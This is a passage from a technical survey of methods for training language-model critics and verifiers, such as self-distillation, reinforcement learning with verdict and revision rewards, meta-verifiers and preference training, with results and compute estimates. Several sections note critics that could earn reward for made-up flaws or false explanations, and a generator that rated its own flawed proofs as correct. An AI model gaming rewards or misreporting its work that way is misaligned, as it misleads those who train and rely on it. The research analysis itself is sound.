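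The researchers measured the feedback by its effect on the generator, rather than having people grade it or testing whether the critic could locate errors. Their sample critiques are mixed. In one problem, each term of a sequence after the 2,020th is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The generator took the limit to be the simple average of the first 2,020 terms. The untrained critic accepted this, while the STV critic correctly pointed out that repeated averaging leads to a different limit.

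Another problem asks for the correction needed when a watch that loses two and a half minutes a day shows a certain time. The generator treated the 140 hours that had passed on the slow watch as 140 true hours. The STV critic rejected the solution, but it first marked 140 hours as wrong and then calculated the correct figure as 140 hours. Only its last sentence, about using the actual elapsed time, comes close to identifying the real error. The untrained critic did worse, since it rejected the solution and then concluded that the answer was right.

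### Smaller critics and a better generator

A critic can be smaller than the generator. Wu and Raghunathan trained smaller Qwen3 models to criticise Qwen3-8B on the Hard set. With the trained 4-billion-parameter critic, the generator solved 26.4 percent of the problems, almost as many as with the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. With the trained 1.7-billion-parameter critic, it solved 21.7 percent, about the same as with the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic. Before training, neither smaller critic was any better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic.

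The critic also remained useful after the researchers trained the generator with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. But this generator was poor at using feedback. With the same amount of compute, the base generator did better by revising its solution than by writing several independent solutions and letting the critic choose one. The trained generator did better with independent solutions, presumably because it had trained only on first attempts.

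Wu and Raghunathan then trained this generator further while keeping the critic fixed. The generator wrote a solution, received the critic's feedback and revised the solution, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was right. On the Hardest set, it solved 27.3 percent of problems after 20 rounds, compared with 16.1 percent when the researchers spent the same number of extra steps on ordinary reinforcement learning.

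The generator's first attempts, made without any critic, also improved. It solved 14.7 percent of the Hardest problems, up from 10.7 percent, and 47.7 percent of the Hard ones, up from 36.7. Most of this gain came from practice at revising rather than from the trained critic. When the generator gave itself feedback during this training, its first-attempt score on both sets together rose from 23.7 to 29.8 percent, compared with 31.2 percent with the STV critic. Good feedback mattered more as the rounds went on. After 20 rounds, the score was 39.4 percent with self-feedback and 43.3 percent with the STV critic.

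### What the method still needs

STV uses no critiques from people or stronger models, but it needs a reference solution for every training problem. Wu and Raghunathan do not say who or what wrote these solutions. If a stronger model wrote them, STV would still depend on that model indirectly, though much less than a critic that copies a stronger model's critiques does.

It also needs some reinforcement learning. The full loss is

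*L* + λ*L*ᵣₗ,

where *L*ᵣₗ is a reinforcement learning loss that rewards the critic when its verdict agrees with the answer key, and λ sets the weight of that loss. According to Wu and Raghunathan's project page, this term keeps the verdicts accurate while distillation improves the feedback. Rewarding verdicts alone helped only slightly, so distillation must contribute a good deal. How much the reward contributes is unknown, because the paper gives neither the value of λ nor any result for a critic trained without the term. The appendix contains only sample critiques.

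STV avoids critiques from stronger supervisors, but the paper doesn't report how long training took, so readers can't tell from the published results whether it also avoids a long reinforcement learning run.

### Why supervised fine-tuning worked for SCRIT

SCRIT improved its critic by fine-tuning it on critiques written with access to a reference solution, but the same basic approach failed in Wu and Raghunathan's comparison. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect.

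| | SCRIT | Supervised fine-tuning in STV |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Training examples | 170,000 | Not stated |
| Filter | The critique's correction had to pass a check | None described |
| Solutions under review | By seven other models | By the generator, the same base model |
| Test | One critique and correction of a fixed solution | Up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision |

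Wu and Raghunathan blame off-policy training, in which the critic learns from the teacher's text, which differs from what the critic writes in use. They don't claim that supervised fine-tuning fails in general, and SCRIT shows that it can work despite this mismatch.

Different tests probably explain much of the conflict. SCRIT made its critic much better at correcting other models' flawed solutions, but barely better at correcting its own. Wu and Raghunathan tested only correction of a model's own solutions, on problems that the generator usually gets wrong, so a gain as small as SCRIT's could easily have gone unnoticed. Wrongly accepting a solution also does more harm in repeated revision, because it ends the process in whichever round it happens.

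Filtering is another likely cause, since SCRIT without its check on corrections was no better than the untrained model at locating errors. If Wu and Raghunathan did not filter the teacher's critiques, their result is consistent with SCRIT's. Distillation may depend less on a filter because the teacher corrects the student's text at every token instead of supplying a finished critique whose flaws the student would also copy.

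The choice of model may also matter. Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and imitating outside text can make such a model worse. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on written solutions to mathematics problems, and all three became slightly worse at solving such problems. SCRIT started from an older model that had more to gain from examples.

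All these explanations are inferences, since no one has run both methods on the same model with the same data. In Wu and Raghunathan's comparison, the supervised critic also seems to have trained without the reward for correct verdicts, so some of STV's advantage may come from reinforcement learning rather than from being on-policy.

### Whether the solution or the prompt does the work

Researchers spent much of 2026 examining why self-distillation works, but they studied problem-solving models, not critics. Their main finding is that the reference solution often contributes little.

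Qwen3 models can answer directly or think first, writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student answered directly, while the teacher saw the solution and was in thinking mode. Adhinarta and colleagues varied these two advantages separately. The table shows the average percentage of competition problems that the trained Qwen3-8B solved when answering directly. The untrained model solved 19.3 percent.

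| What the teacher saw | Thinking teacher | Direct-answer teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The solution to this problem | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The results depended heavily on whether the teacher could think, but not on whether it saw the correct solution. The students had apparently learned to think even with thinking turned off. In that mode, up to 70 percent of their responses contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, which the untrained model never produced. When the students were allowed to think during the test, all six versions scored between 64.5 and 65.3 percent, only slightly above the untrained model's 63.1 percent.

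Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, reached a similar conclusion with a teacher and student that both answered directly. They gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that this was not a hint. Qwen3-8B's average score across three competitions rose from 20.4 percent to 41.4 percent, compared with 31.1 percent when the teacher saw the solution to the actual problem.

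The example still had to be suitable. With Qwen3-4B, one fixed algebra problem worked well throughout training, even when the researchers put an error in its solution. A trivial example about 1 + 1 cut accuracy on one competition from 23.2 percent to 5.2 percent, and physics examples also left the model worse than before training. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial worked example leads the teacher to write in a useful way, which the student then learns.

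The two studies got different results with teachers that answer directly. With Qwen3-8B, such a teacher produced a gain of more than 10 points for Ichihara's team and almost no gain for Adhinarta's. Ichihara's team trained each version only once, so some of the differences between its versions may be due to chance. Both teams found that a solution to the wrong problem worked at least about as well as a solution to the right one.

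Zhang and colleagues found that giving the teacher a solution helped only a little. They prepared six kinds of reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the answer alone to a complete record of the reasoning, and compared teachers given each kind with a teacher given none. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points without a reference and 3.1 when the teacher had a polished solution, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds at once. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the full record added 2.0 points halfway through training, but the model ended up worse than it started. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* that more information does not always make a better teacher, and that the best choice depends on the task and the size of the student.

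Some of the reported gains may also come from memorising problems. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a related method that shows the teacher a successful attempt and error messages from running code. The method's developers had trained and tested on the same programming problems, using different test cases. When Adhinarta's team tested three models on new problems, the method lowered their scores by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 2.6 to 4.9. Training on any one of four sciences lowered average accuracy in other fields by 7.1 to 16.6 points.

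### Information the student cannot have

A teacher with a reference solution may be right because of information the student lacks. Suppose the student is a critic reviewing many answers, half of them sound and half flawed, that it cannot tell apart. The teacher checks the reference and assigns "accept" a probability of 90 percent for the sound answers and 10 percent for the flawed ones. The best the student can do is assign 50 percent to every answer, which leaves it less certain than the teacher and no more accurate than before.

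Hossain and colleagues prove a general version of this for forward KL divergence, which many self-distillation methods use in place of Jensen-Shannon. The best possible student matches the average of the teacher's predictions over all the references consistent with what the student sees. Training cannot reduce the remaining loss, which equals the information that the teacher's next token carries about the reference beyond what the student can see. In the example, this loss is ln 2 minus the teacher's uncertainty of 0.325, or 0.368 nats.

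They also measured how much the reference helps the teacher by cutting off attempts at mathematics problems partway through and having Qwen3-1.7B finish them. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 37 percent of the time by itself, 77 percent with the correct solution in view and 32 percent with an unrelated one. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 95 percent by itself and 99 percent with the correct solution. The reference therefore makes the teacher much better at repairing flawed work, but that is also where the student is least able to imitate the teacher.

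The other danger is leakage: a student that copies a well-informed teacher may learn to write as if it had seen the solution. In the coat example, it might state that the price should be 198 euros before calculating anything. On a harder problem, it would state a number that it had no way of finding. *H2SD* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk, along with unstable training, as a reason not to match the teacher directly when the student has already succeeded.

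Some of the STV critic's feedback may show leakage. In two geometry problems, it criticized the generator for not using coordinate geometry. A teacher comparing the answer with a reference that used coordinate geometry might naturally make this criticism, but using a different method is not an error. In both cases, the critic also identified a real mistake, an assumption the generator had not justified.

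### Larger models

The benefit of self-distillation may shrink as models grow. Hossain and colleagues measured gains of 3.05 points for a solver with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for one with 4 billion and only 0.14 for one with 8 billion. They argue that a stronger student has less to learn from a reference, yet around 70 percent of the training still falls on attempts that never reach a right answer. When they trained only on attempts that reached a right answer, the gain stayed above 3 points at all three sizes.

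The decline is less certain than it looks from these figures. Standard self-distillation gained about 2.2 points when the largest model was trained for longer on more problems, and most of the results come from single runs.

Results for larger solvers are also mixed. Cai and colleagues trained models with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters, using hints from a stronger model as the reference. Self-distillation improved both models' average scores across mathematics and three kinds of puzzle, but by less than reinforcement learning did. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 15.7 to 0.8 percent on one kind of number puzzle, but rose from 0 to 11.7 percent on mazes it had never solved, compared with 0.8 percent under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model never succeeds, but a hint can still give the teacher something to pass on. Wu,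 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, found that self-distillation lowered the average mathematics score of both models they tested, which had 4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

### How far the criticism applies to critics

A reference solution should help a critic more than it helps a solver. An unrelated example may be enough to prompt a solver to reason in a better style, but a critic has to decide whether a particular answer is wrong, and only a solution to the same problem helps with that. Hossain's experiment with interrupted attempts supports this view, since an unrelated solution did not help with repairing flawed work, which is close to what a critic does. In SCRIT's experiments, critiques written with a reference were better training material than those written without one.

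The limit on what a student can imitate may also be less severe. The coat problem and its solution contain everything needed to find the error, so a critic can learn to look for it. The limit applies to errors the critic could not find however carefully it looked. For those, it can at best learn how often such answers are wrong.

Wu and Raghunathan did not run a control in which the teacher was given a solution to a different problem, so part of STV's gain could come from the wording of the teacher's prompt or the reward for correct verdicts, rather than from the solution itself. They kept similar problems out of their test sets, so memorised problems are an unlikely explanation. They applied the method separately to mathematics and science, and did not test whether a critic trained on one can judge the other. They trained no critic with more than 8 billion parameters, and list larger models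 as an open question.

The length of the critic's own reasoning could also matter. When Zhang and colleagues had students write long chains of thought during training instead of short direct answers, the same teacher and references made both models worse.

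## What reinforcement learning adds to a critic, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning can train a critic without example critiques if something can score the critic's own critiques. Two kinds of reward can do this without human labels. A verdict reward is 1 if the critic's verdict matches the answer key or test results, and 0 otherwise. A revision reward is 1 if the generator's answer is correct after it is revised using the critique, and 0 otherwise.

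These rewards have the same weaknesses as the corresponding measures of critique quality. A critic can earn the verdict reward with a false explanation, and the revision reward depends on the generator as well as the critic. The revision reward also takes more compute, because the generator must write a new answer for every critique.

### Rewarding successful revisions

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the revision reward to train a critic of computer programs. Their method, CTRL, starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one as the critic and one as the generator, and trains only the critic.

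Before reinforcement learning, the critic goes through supervised fine-tuning. A sandbox runs each program against its tests and turns the outcome into a hint. If the program fails some tests, the hint contains the input, the expected output and the actual output. If it fails all of them, the hint is to start again. The model writes a critique using the hint, then trains on that critique without the hint. SCRIT uses the same idea, but with a reference solution instead of test results.

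In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic writes eight critiques of each program, the generator revises the program once for each critique, and the sandbox tests the revisions. Training compares each critique with the other seven by computing

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *R*ᵢ is the reward for critique *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Critiques with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. If two of the eight revisions pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the two successful critiques get about 1.73 each and the six others −0.58.

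If all eight revisions fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. When a critique has a 5 percent chance of leading to a successful revision, all eight fail about 66 percent of the time, so about two thirds of the work on such problems is wasted. This is one reason to fine-tune the critic before reinforcement learning.

The table shows the results of one revision on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. All figures are percentages of all the problems.

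| Source of feedback | Solved | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning made the critic fix more broken programs but also break more working ones, so the share of correct programs did not change. Reinforcement learning made it fix more and break fewer, and the trained critic helped as much without test results as the untrained one did with them. Although it had trained only on single revisions, it brought the share of correct programs to 16.24 percent after five rounds of revision.

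The gains were much smaller elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, one revision with the trained critic raised the share solved from 30.5 to 33.2 percent, compared with 32.1 percent with the untrained critic. When GPT-4o was the generator, the trained critic helped more than the untrained one on CodeContests but less on LiveCodeBench.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding bugs. Revisions based on the trained critic's advice had an average similarity to the original programs of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for revisions based on self-critique. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic recommends major changes. But a critic that often prompts the generator to start again with a better algorithm would produce the same pattern and earn as much reward for its revisions. The revised programs also timed out more often, on 16.6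 percent of LiveCodeBench problems compared with 10.5 percent for the original programs.

Reinforcement learning improved CTRL's verdicts only slightly. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score for verdicts, averaged over programs that passed and programs that failed, from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.1.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, investigated why revision rewards leave verdicts weak. They trained a critic with 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics and tried three rewards:

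- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong
- the change in correctness from the first answer to the revised one
- 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but hardly got better at repairing wrong ones. Their similar results make sense because the correctness of the first answer is fixed before the critic writes anything, so subtracting it changes every critique's reward by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, presumably because it rewarded a repair five times as much as leaving a right answer alone. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

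Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The first uses only the verdict reward. The second maximises

*r*ᵣₑᵥᵢₛᵢₒₙ + β₁*r*ᵥₑᵣ𝒹ᵢ𝒸ₜ − β₂*K*,

where *K* measures how far the critic has moved from its state at the end of the first stage, and β₁ and β₂ are weights. The critic thus learns to give useful advice without losing its ability to judge. It starts from fine-tuning on 6,000 critiques, which a small general model wrote and the researchers filtered by whether the revision succeeded.

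The table gives results for critics and generators with 7 billion parameters. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school problems. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | MATH: right after revision | MATH: right verdicts | GSM8K: right after revision | GSM8K: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
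| CTRL's method | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

On a third set, the multiple-choice problems of AQuA, the fine-tuned critic lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 59.5 percent, while Critique-RL raised it to 65.8.

Critique-RL improved the critic's advice as well as its verdicts, apparently because learning to judge helps a critic explain. In another test, Xi and colleagues supplied the correct verdicts, so the critics only had to give advice. The generator scored 55.7 percent on MATH with the fine-tuned critic, 57.6 percent with CTRL's method and 63.1 percent with Critique-RL.

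The order of the stages matters less than having both rewards. With 3-billion-parameter models, the full method scored 48.6 percent on MATH. Skipping the first stage lowered the score to 47.6 percent, and skipping the second lowered it to 45.9. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty *K* from the second stage lowered the score to 47.3 percent and the share of correct verdicts from 82.8 to 77.7 percent.

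The critic was much less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Xi and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter critics judge Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's solutions to TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. Only 21.4 percent of the solutions were correct, so a critic that rejected everything would have been right 78.6 percent of the time. The fine-tuned critic was right 23.0 percent of the time and the one trained with CTRL's method 21.1 percent, about what they would have scored by approving everything. Critique-RL's critic was right 46.6 percent of the time because it approved fewer wrong solutions, but it still approved many.

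On MATH, using reinforcement learning to train a critic worked better than using it to train the generator directly. The 7-billion-parameter generator reached 49.8 percent accuracy when trained directly, while an ordinary generator with a Critique-RL critic reached 58.4 percent. Using the critic requires three pieces of text per problem (an answer, a critique and a revision), but even a majority vote over 12 answers from the directly trained generator reached only 56.8 percent. SCoRe, which trains one model to correct itself, reached 56.5 percent.

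A strong teacher did not guarantee a better result either. Xi and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter critic, trained with Critique-RL, with one trained with SuperCorrect, a method that learns from a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, revised answers were right 75.9 percent of the time with Critique-RL and 72.8 percent with SuperCorrect. The critics' verdicts on answers were right 87.4 percent of the time with Critique-RL and 62.2 percent with SuperCorrect. SuperCorrect treats the teacher's text as good and the student's as bad, and the researchers suspect that this harmed the critic's judgment, because the student's work on such easy problems is often just as good. The result is stronger evidence against this way of using a teacher than against distillation in general.

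### A second critic to check the first

Neither reward directly checks whether a reported flaw exists. For mathematical proofs, the revision reward also requires a judge, because there is no final answer to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both problems by using human labels.

Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. A critic was then trained to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score and *s*′ was the critic's prediction. The critic could therefore earn the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score, even if it had made up the problems it listed.

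The researchers then had experts score the critiques themselves and trained a meta-verifier to predict these scores. Its rating became another factor in the critic's reward:

*R* = *R*_format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*_meta,

where *R*_format is 1 if the critique follows the required format. Because the factors multiply, a critique with the right score and an entirely invented flaw earns nothing. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that supplied the reward also gave these ratings, however, so some of the gain could come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier likes.

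Wu and Raghunathan gained little from a similar reward, but their critic was much smaller and their meta-verifier wasn't trained on expert scores. Their result therefore doesn't show that the original method fails.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also needs fewer human labels as training goes on. For each new proof, the critic writes many critiques, and the meta-verifier checks each reported problem several times. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score pass this check, the proof is labelled with that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases go to human experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

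Repeated critiques can find flaws that a single critique would usually miss. If one critique has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 16 independent critiques will find it 97 percent of the time. Repetition also produces more false alarms, which the meta-verifier has to remove. The procedure will still label a flawed proof correct if the critic is unable to detect its flaws, however many critiques it writes.

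The generator also learns to judge its own proofs. Its reward weights proof quality at 0.76 and accurate self-assessment at 0.24. A hopeless proof with a correct explanation of its flaws can therefore receive 0.24, while the same proof rated as perfect receives nothing. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment term because the generator had tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws in them.

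### Critics that go out of date

A critic trained on one generator's mistakes may be less useful once the generator has stopped making them. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that a frozen critic's feedback becomes less useful as an agent improves at tasks such as shopping online, searching for information or working in simulated homes and laboratories. Early in training, the agent makes crude mistakes and benefits from general hints, but its later mistakes are subtle and hard to locate.

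Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the agent together. The agent attempts a task and gets a score, the critic writes several critiques, and the agent tries again with each one. The new scores train both models. If the score rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the critic's reward is

ln[(1 − *s*₀ + η) / (1 − *s*₁ + η)],

where η is a small positive constant. This formula gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale, where they are harder to achieve. With η at 0.1, for example, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, and one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29.

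Across four kinds of task, an agent with 4 billion parameters averaged 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training budget. The largest difference was in searching for information, where the agent scored 47.3 with ECHO and 33.3 without it. The comparison combines the benefit of having a critic with the benefit of updating it, so it doesn't show how much a frozen critic would have achieved.

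A critic can stay useful for a while without further training, as the Self-Trained Verification critic did while its generator kept training. That generator worked on one kind of problem, however, while ECHO's agents could barely do three of their four tasks at first and changed far more.

### How accurate a source of rewards has to be

A critic that supplies rewards for training a generator may be able to make many mistakes without doing much harm. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. A generator that is right with probability *p* will then earn an average reward of

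*f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

As long as *t* is greater than *f*, random errors weaken the signal, but the reward still rises as the generator improves. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, the signal is 80 percent of its full strength, and averaging out the noise takes roughly 1.6 times as many samples as it would without errors. If *t* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.4, it takes about 11 times as many.

This calculation is too optimistic for errors that follow a pattern. Once a generator produces a kind of wrong answer that the critic accepts, training will make that kind more common, so *f* will rise. Repeated revision similarly fooled Wu and Raghunathan's untrained critic, even though the generator was not being trained. Even a perfectly accurate verifier can stall learning if its scores barely separate better answers from worse ones, as Razin and colleagues show in work cited by *Aletheia*.

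### What each part of the recipe is worth

*Aletheia* also provides the main controlled comparison of training costs. It trains verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to read between two and five programs and pick the only one that passes every test. Random guessing would succeed 32.1 percent of the time. In the full recipe, the verifier writes long reasoning traces before it answers, learns from its wrong choices as well as its right ones, and trains on text generated by its current version. All three features are expensive, and the paper removes them one at a time.

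To remove on-policy sampling, they used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains on stored pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response, *y*⁺, is better than the other, *y*⁻. The loss is

*L* = −ln σ(β[ln(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]),

where π is the probability that the model now gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If *y*⁺ becomes 2.7 times as likely and *y*⁻ 2.7 times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.60 with β at 0.1. The model doesn't have to write anything during training, which is why DPO is usually much cheaper than reinforcement learning.

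The table shows how often each verifier chose the right program, averaged over four test sets, with the cost per training step in brackets. All the runs lasted 781 steps.

| Recipe | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 44.4% ($7.81) | 65.1% ($15.10) | 80.5% ($36.99) |
| Short explanations instead of long reasoning | 35.4% ($0.59) | 50.1% ($2.07) | 54.3% ($9.46) |
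| No negative examples | 32.3% ($4.17) | 52.7% ($6.95) | 67.2% ($12.91) |
| No on-policy sampling (DPO) | 21.1% ($5.95) | 55.9% ($6.40) | 73.9% ($7.09) |

At 14 billion parameters, DPO came within 6.6 points of the full recipe. A whole run cost about $5,500 with DPO and $28,900 with the full recipe, or 5.2 times as much. These amounts assume that an hour on one H200 processor costs $10.60, so the ratio is a better guide than the dollar figures.

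Small verifiers needed on-policy training. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier did worse than random guessing after DPO, mainly because it gave a readable answer only 43 percent of the time. Long reasoning, by contrast, mattered most for the largest verifier.

DPO, which takes less compute than the full recipe, did about as well on one kind of test but worse on another. When the wrong programs passed at least 70 percent of their tests, the 14-billion-parameter DPO verifier chose correctly 67.6 percent of the time, and the full recipe 66.8 percent. When misleading comments or similar tricks disguised the right program, DPO chose correctly 71.1 percent of the time, and the full recipe 83.7 percent. The full recipe's advantage was also larger in ranking all the programs, which matters more for supplying rewards. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is uninformative, the full recipe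 scored 52.0 and DPO 41.5.

In a more realistic test, the verifiers chose among 16 solutions to each of 1,055 programming problems. Random choice solved 15.6 percent of the problems, and a perfect verifier would have solved 26.2 percent. The 14-billion-parameter DPO verifier reached 23.8 percent and the full recipe reached 24.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

*Aletheia* includes verifiers fine-tuned only on the correct responses in the DPO data. The one with 14 billion parameters scored 58.6 percent, over 15 points less than DPO achieved by also using the incorrect responses. If this result carries over to written critiques, most methods that fine-tune critics on filtered critiques could benefit from using the rejected ones as negative examples. SCRIT, for instance, discards nearly half of its critiques.

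That is uncertain, because *Aletheia* tests the choice of a program, not the quality of a critique. The reward doesn't check the reasoning, and the standard prompt calls for only the chosen option as final text. The experiment is also less independent of stronger supervisors than it appears, because all the models in the table except the verifiers with short explanations began as checkpoints already trained to reason at length by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The verifiers with short explanations started from ordinary instruction-tuned models, so part of their disadvantage may come from that difference.

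In a repeat with another model family, Olmo3 at 7 billion parameters, the full recipe again ranked first and short explanations last, but DPO did slightly worse than training without negative examples. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds.

### Making the data can cost more than training on it

Offline training looks cheap partly because cost estimates usually leave out the production of the data. *Aletheia* includes it. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 50,000 prompts to build the DPO pairs, which explains why DPO cost almost as much for the smallest verifier as for the largest. If training cost is proportional to model size, the three DPO prices imply that about $5.80 of the $7.09 per step at 14 billion parameters paid for the data. On that estimate, a developer who already had the data could train another verifier of that size for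 about $1,000.

SCRIT's bill probably has a similar shape. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on one. Assume that each critique is 1,000 tokens long. Writing 665,000 critiques with a 72-billion-parameter model then takes

2 × (72 × 10⁹) × 1,000 × 665,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Validating the corrections takes about as much again if the validation texts are equally long. One pass of training over the 170,000 selected examples takes

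6 × (72 × 10⁹) × 1,000 × 170,000 ≈ 7.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Making the data would therefore take about 2.6 times as much computation as training on it. The real ratio could be higher, because this estimate leaves out the roughly 3 million solutions that the seven other models wrote, and processors usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Training for more than one pass over the data would lower the ratio.

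CTRL's published settings allow a similar estimate for reinforcement learning. It used 18,820 problems, four programs per problem, eight critiques per program and two passes, which makes 1.2 million critiques and as many revisions. CTRL's figures in the table are probably too high because they count every critique at the 768-token limit and every revision at 1,000 tokens. They are in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

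| Step | SCRIT, 72 billion parameters | CTRL, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Writing critiques | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Validating or revising | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Training | 7.3 | 17.8 |
| Total | 26.5 | 31.4 |

With models of equal size, CTRL's run would take about 2.7 times as much computation as SCRIT's. That difference is much smaller than one might expect when comparing a few hours of fine-tuning with a long reinforcement learning run. These estimates leave out the computation for CTRL's initial programs, its fine-tuning stage and running the tests.

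Reinforcement learning gets much more expensive when the critic reasons at length. In *Aletheia*, each step of the full recipe for a 14-billion-parameter model cost $8.56 with reasoning limited to about 4,000 tokens and $36.99 with a limit of about 16,000. The shorter limit reduced the score from 80.5 to 62.7 percent. DPO was cheaper and better than the full recipe with the shorter limit, so a developer with a tight budget may do better to keep the long reasoning and give up on-policy sampling.

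### The methods side by side

The gains in the following table are not directly comparable, because the methods' base models, tasks and points of comparison differ. A gain of 4 points for a 72-billion-parameter critic may be harder to achieve than a gain of 7 for a much smaller one. Gains are percentages unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Outside input | Training | Reported gain | Reported cost |
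|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIT, 72 billion parameters | Known answers; solutions by seven other models | Supervised fine-tuning | Correction accuracy on sound and flawed solutions: 57.7 to 62.1 | Several hours on 32 GPUs for fine-tuning; data generation not reported |
| Self-Trained Verification, 8 billion | Reference solutions and an answer key | Self-distillation with some reinforcement learning | Hard mathematics problems solved in up to 20 rounds: 20.6 to 27.4 | Not reported |
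| CTRL, 32 billion | Program tests | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | CodeContests problems solved after one revision: 8.4 to 11.8 | Number of samples reported; GPU hours not reported |
| Critique-RL, 7 billion | Answer key | Fine-tuning, then two stages of reinforcement learning | MATH answers right after revision: 51.8 with fine-tuning alone, 58.4 in full | 500 steps per stage on 8 GPUs; GPU hours not reported |
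| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert scores for proofs and critiques | Reinforcement learning with a meta-verifier | Meta-verifier's rating of critiques, out of 1: 0.85 to 0.96 | Not reported |
| *Aletheia*, DPO, 14 billion | Program tests; starting model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Offline preference training | Right program chosen: 73.9, compared with 32.1 for guessing | $7.09 per step, including data |
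| *Aletheia*, full recipe, 14 billion | Program tests; starting model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | Right program chosen: 80.5, compared with 32.1 for guessing | $36.99 per step |

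## Critics for tasks that have no answer key

Essays, health advice and research plans have no answer key. Two good essays on the same subject may hardly share a sentence, and experts may disagree about which is better. SCRIT shows the critic a reference solution while it writes its critique, but for these tasks a developer has no reference solution to show, or to use for discarding critiques that disagree with it. The usual reinforcement learning rewards don't work either, because they depend on checking whether an answer is right.

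Critic-RM uses human preferences in place of an answer key. Several research groups have tried to do without either, and instead use agreement among a model's own attempts, the model's progress during training, a source document, or the effect of a critique on the reviser.

Most of the methods below produce grading criteria, or rubrics, instead of critiques. A model writes the criteria for a request, and a judge model marks each answer against them. The failed criteria show what an answer lacks, but unlike a critique, they don't locate or explain the flaw. Only TAISCORE trains a model to write critiques.

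### Agreement among attempts

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, build a reference answer out of many attempts. They assume that a model's attempts differ where it is unsure, so that together they contain more than any one of them. Training on a request has four steps:

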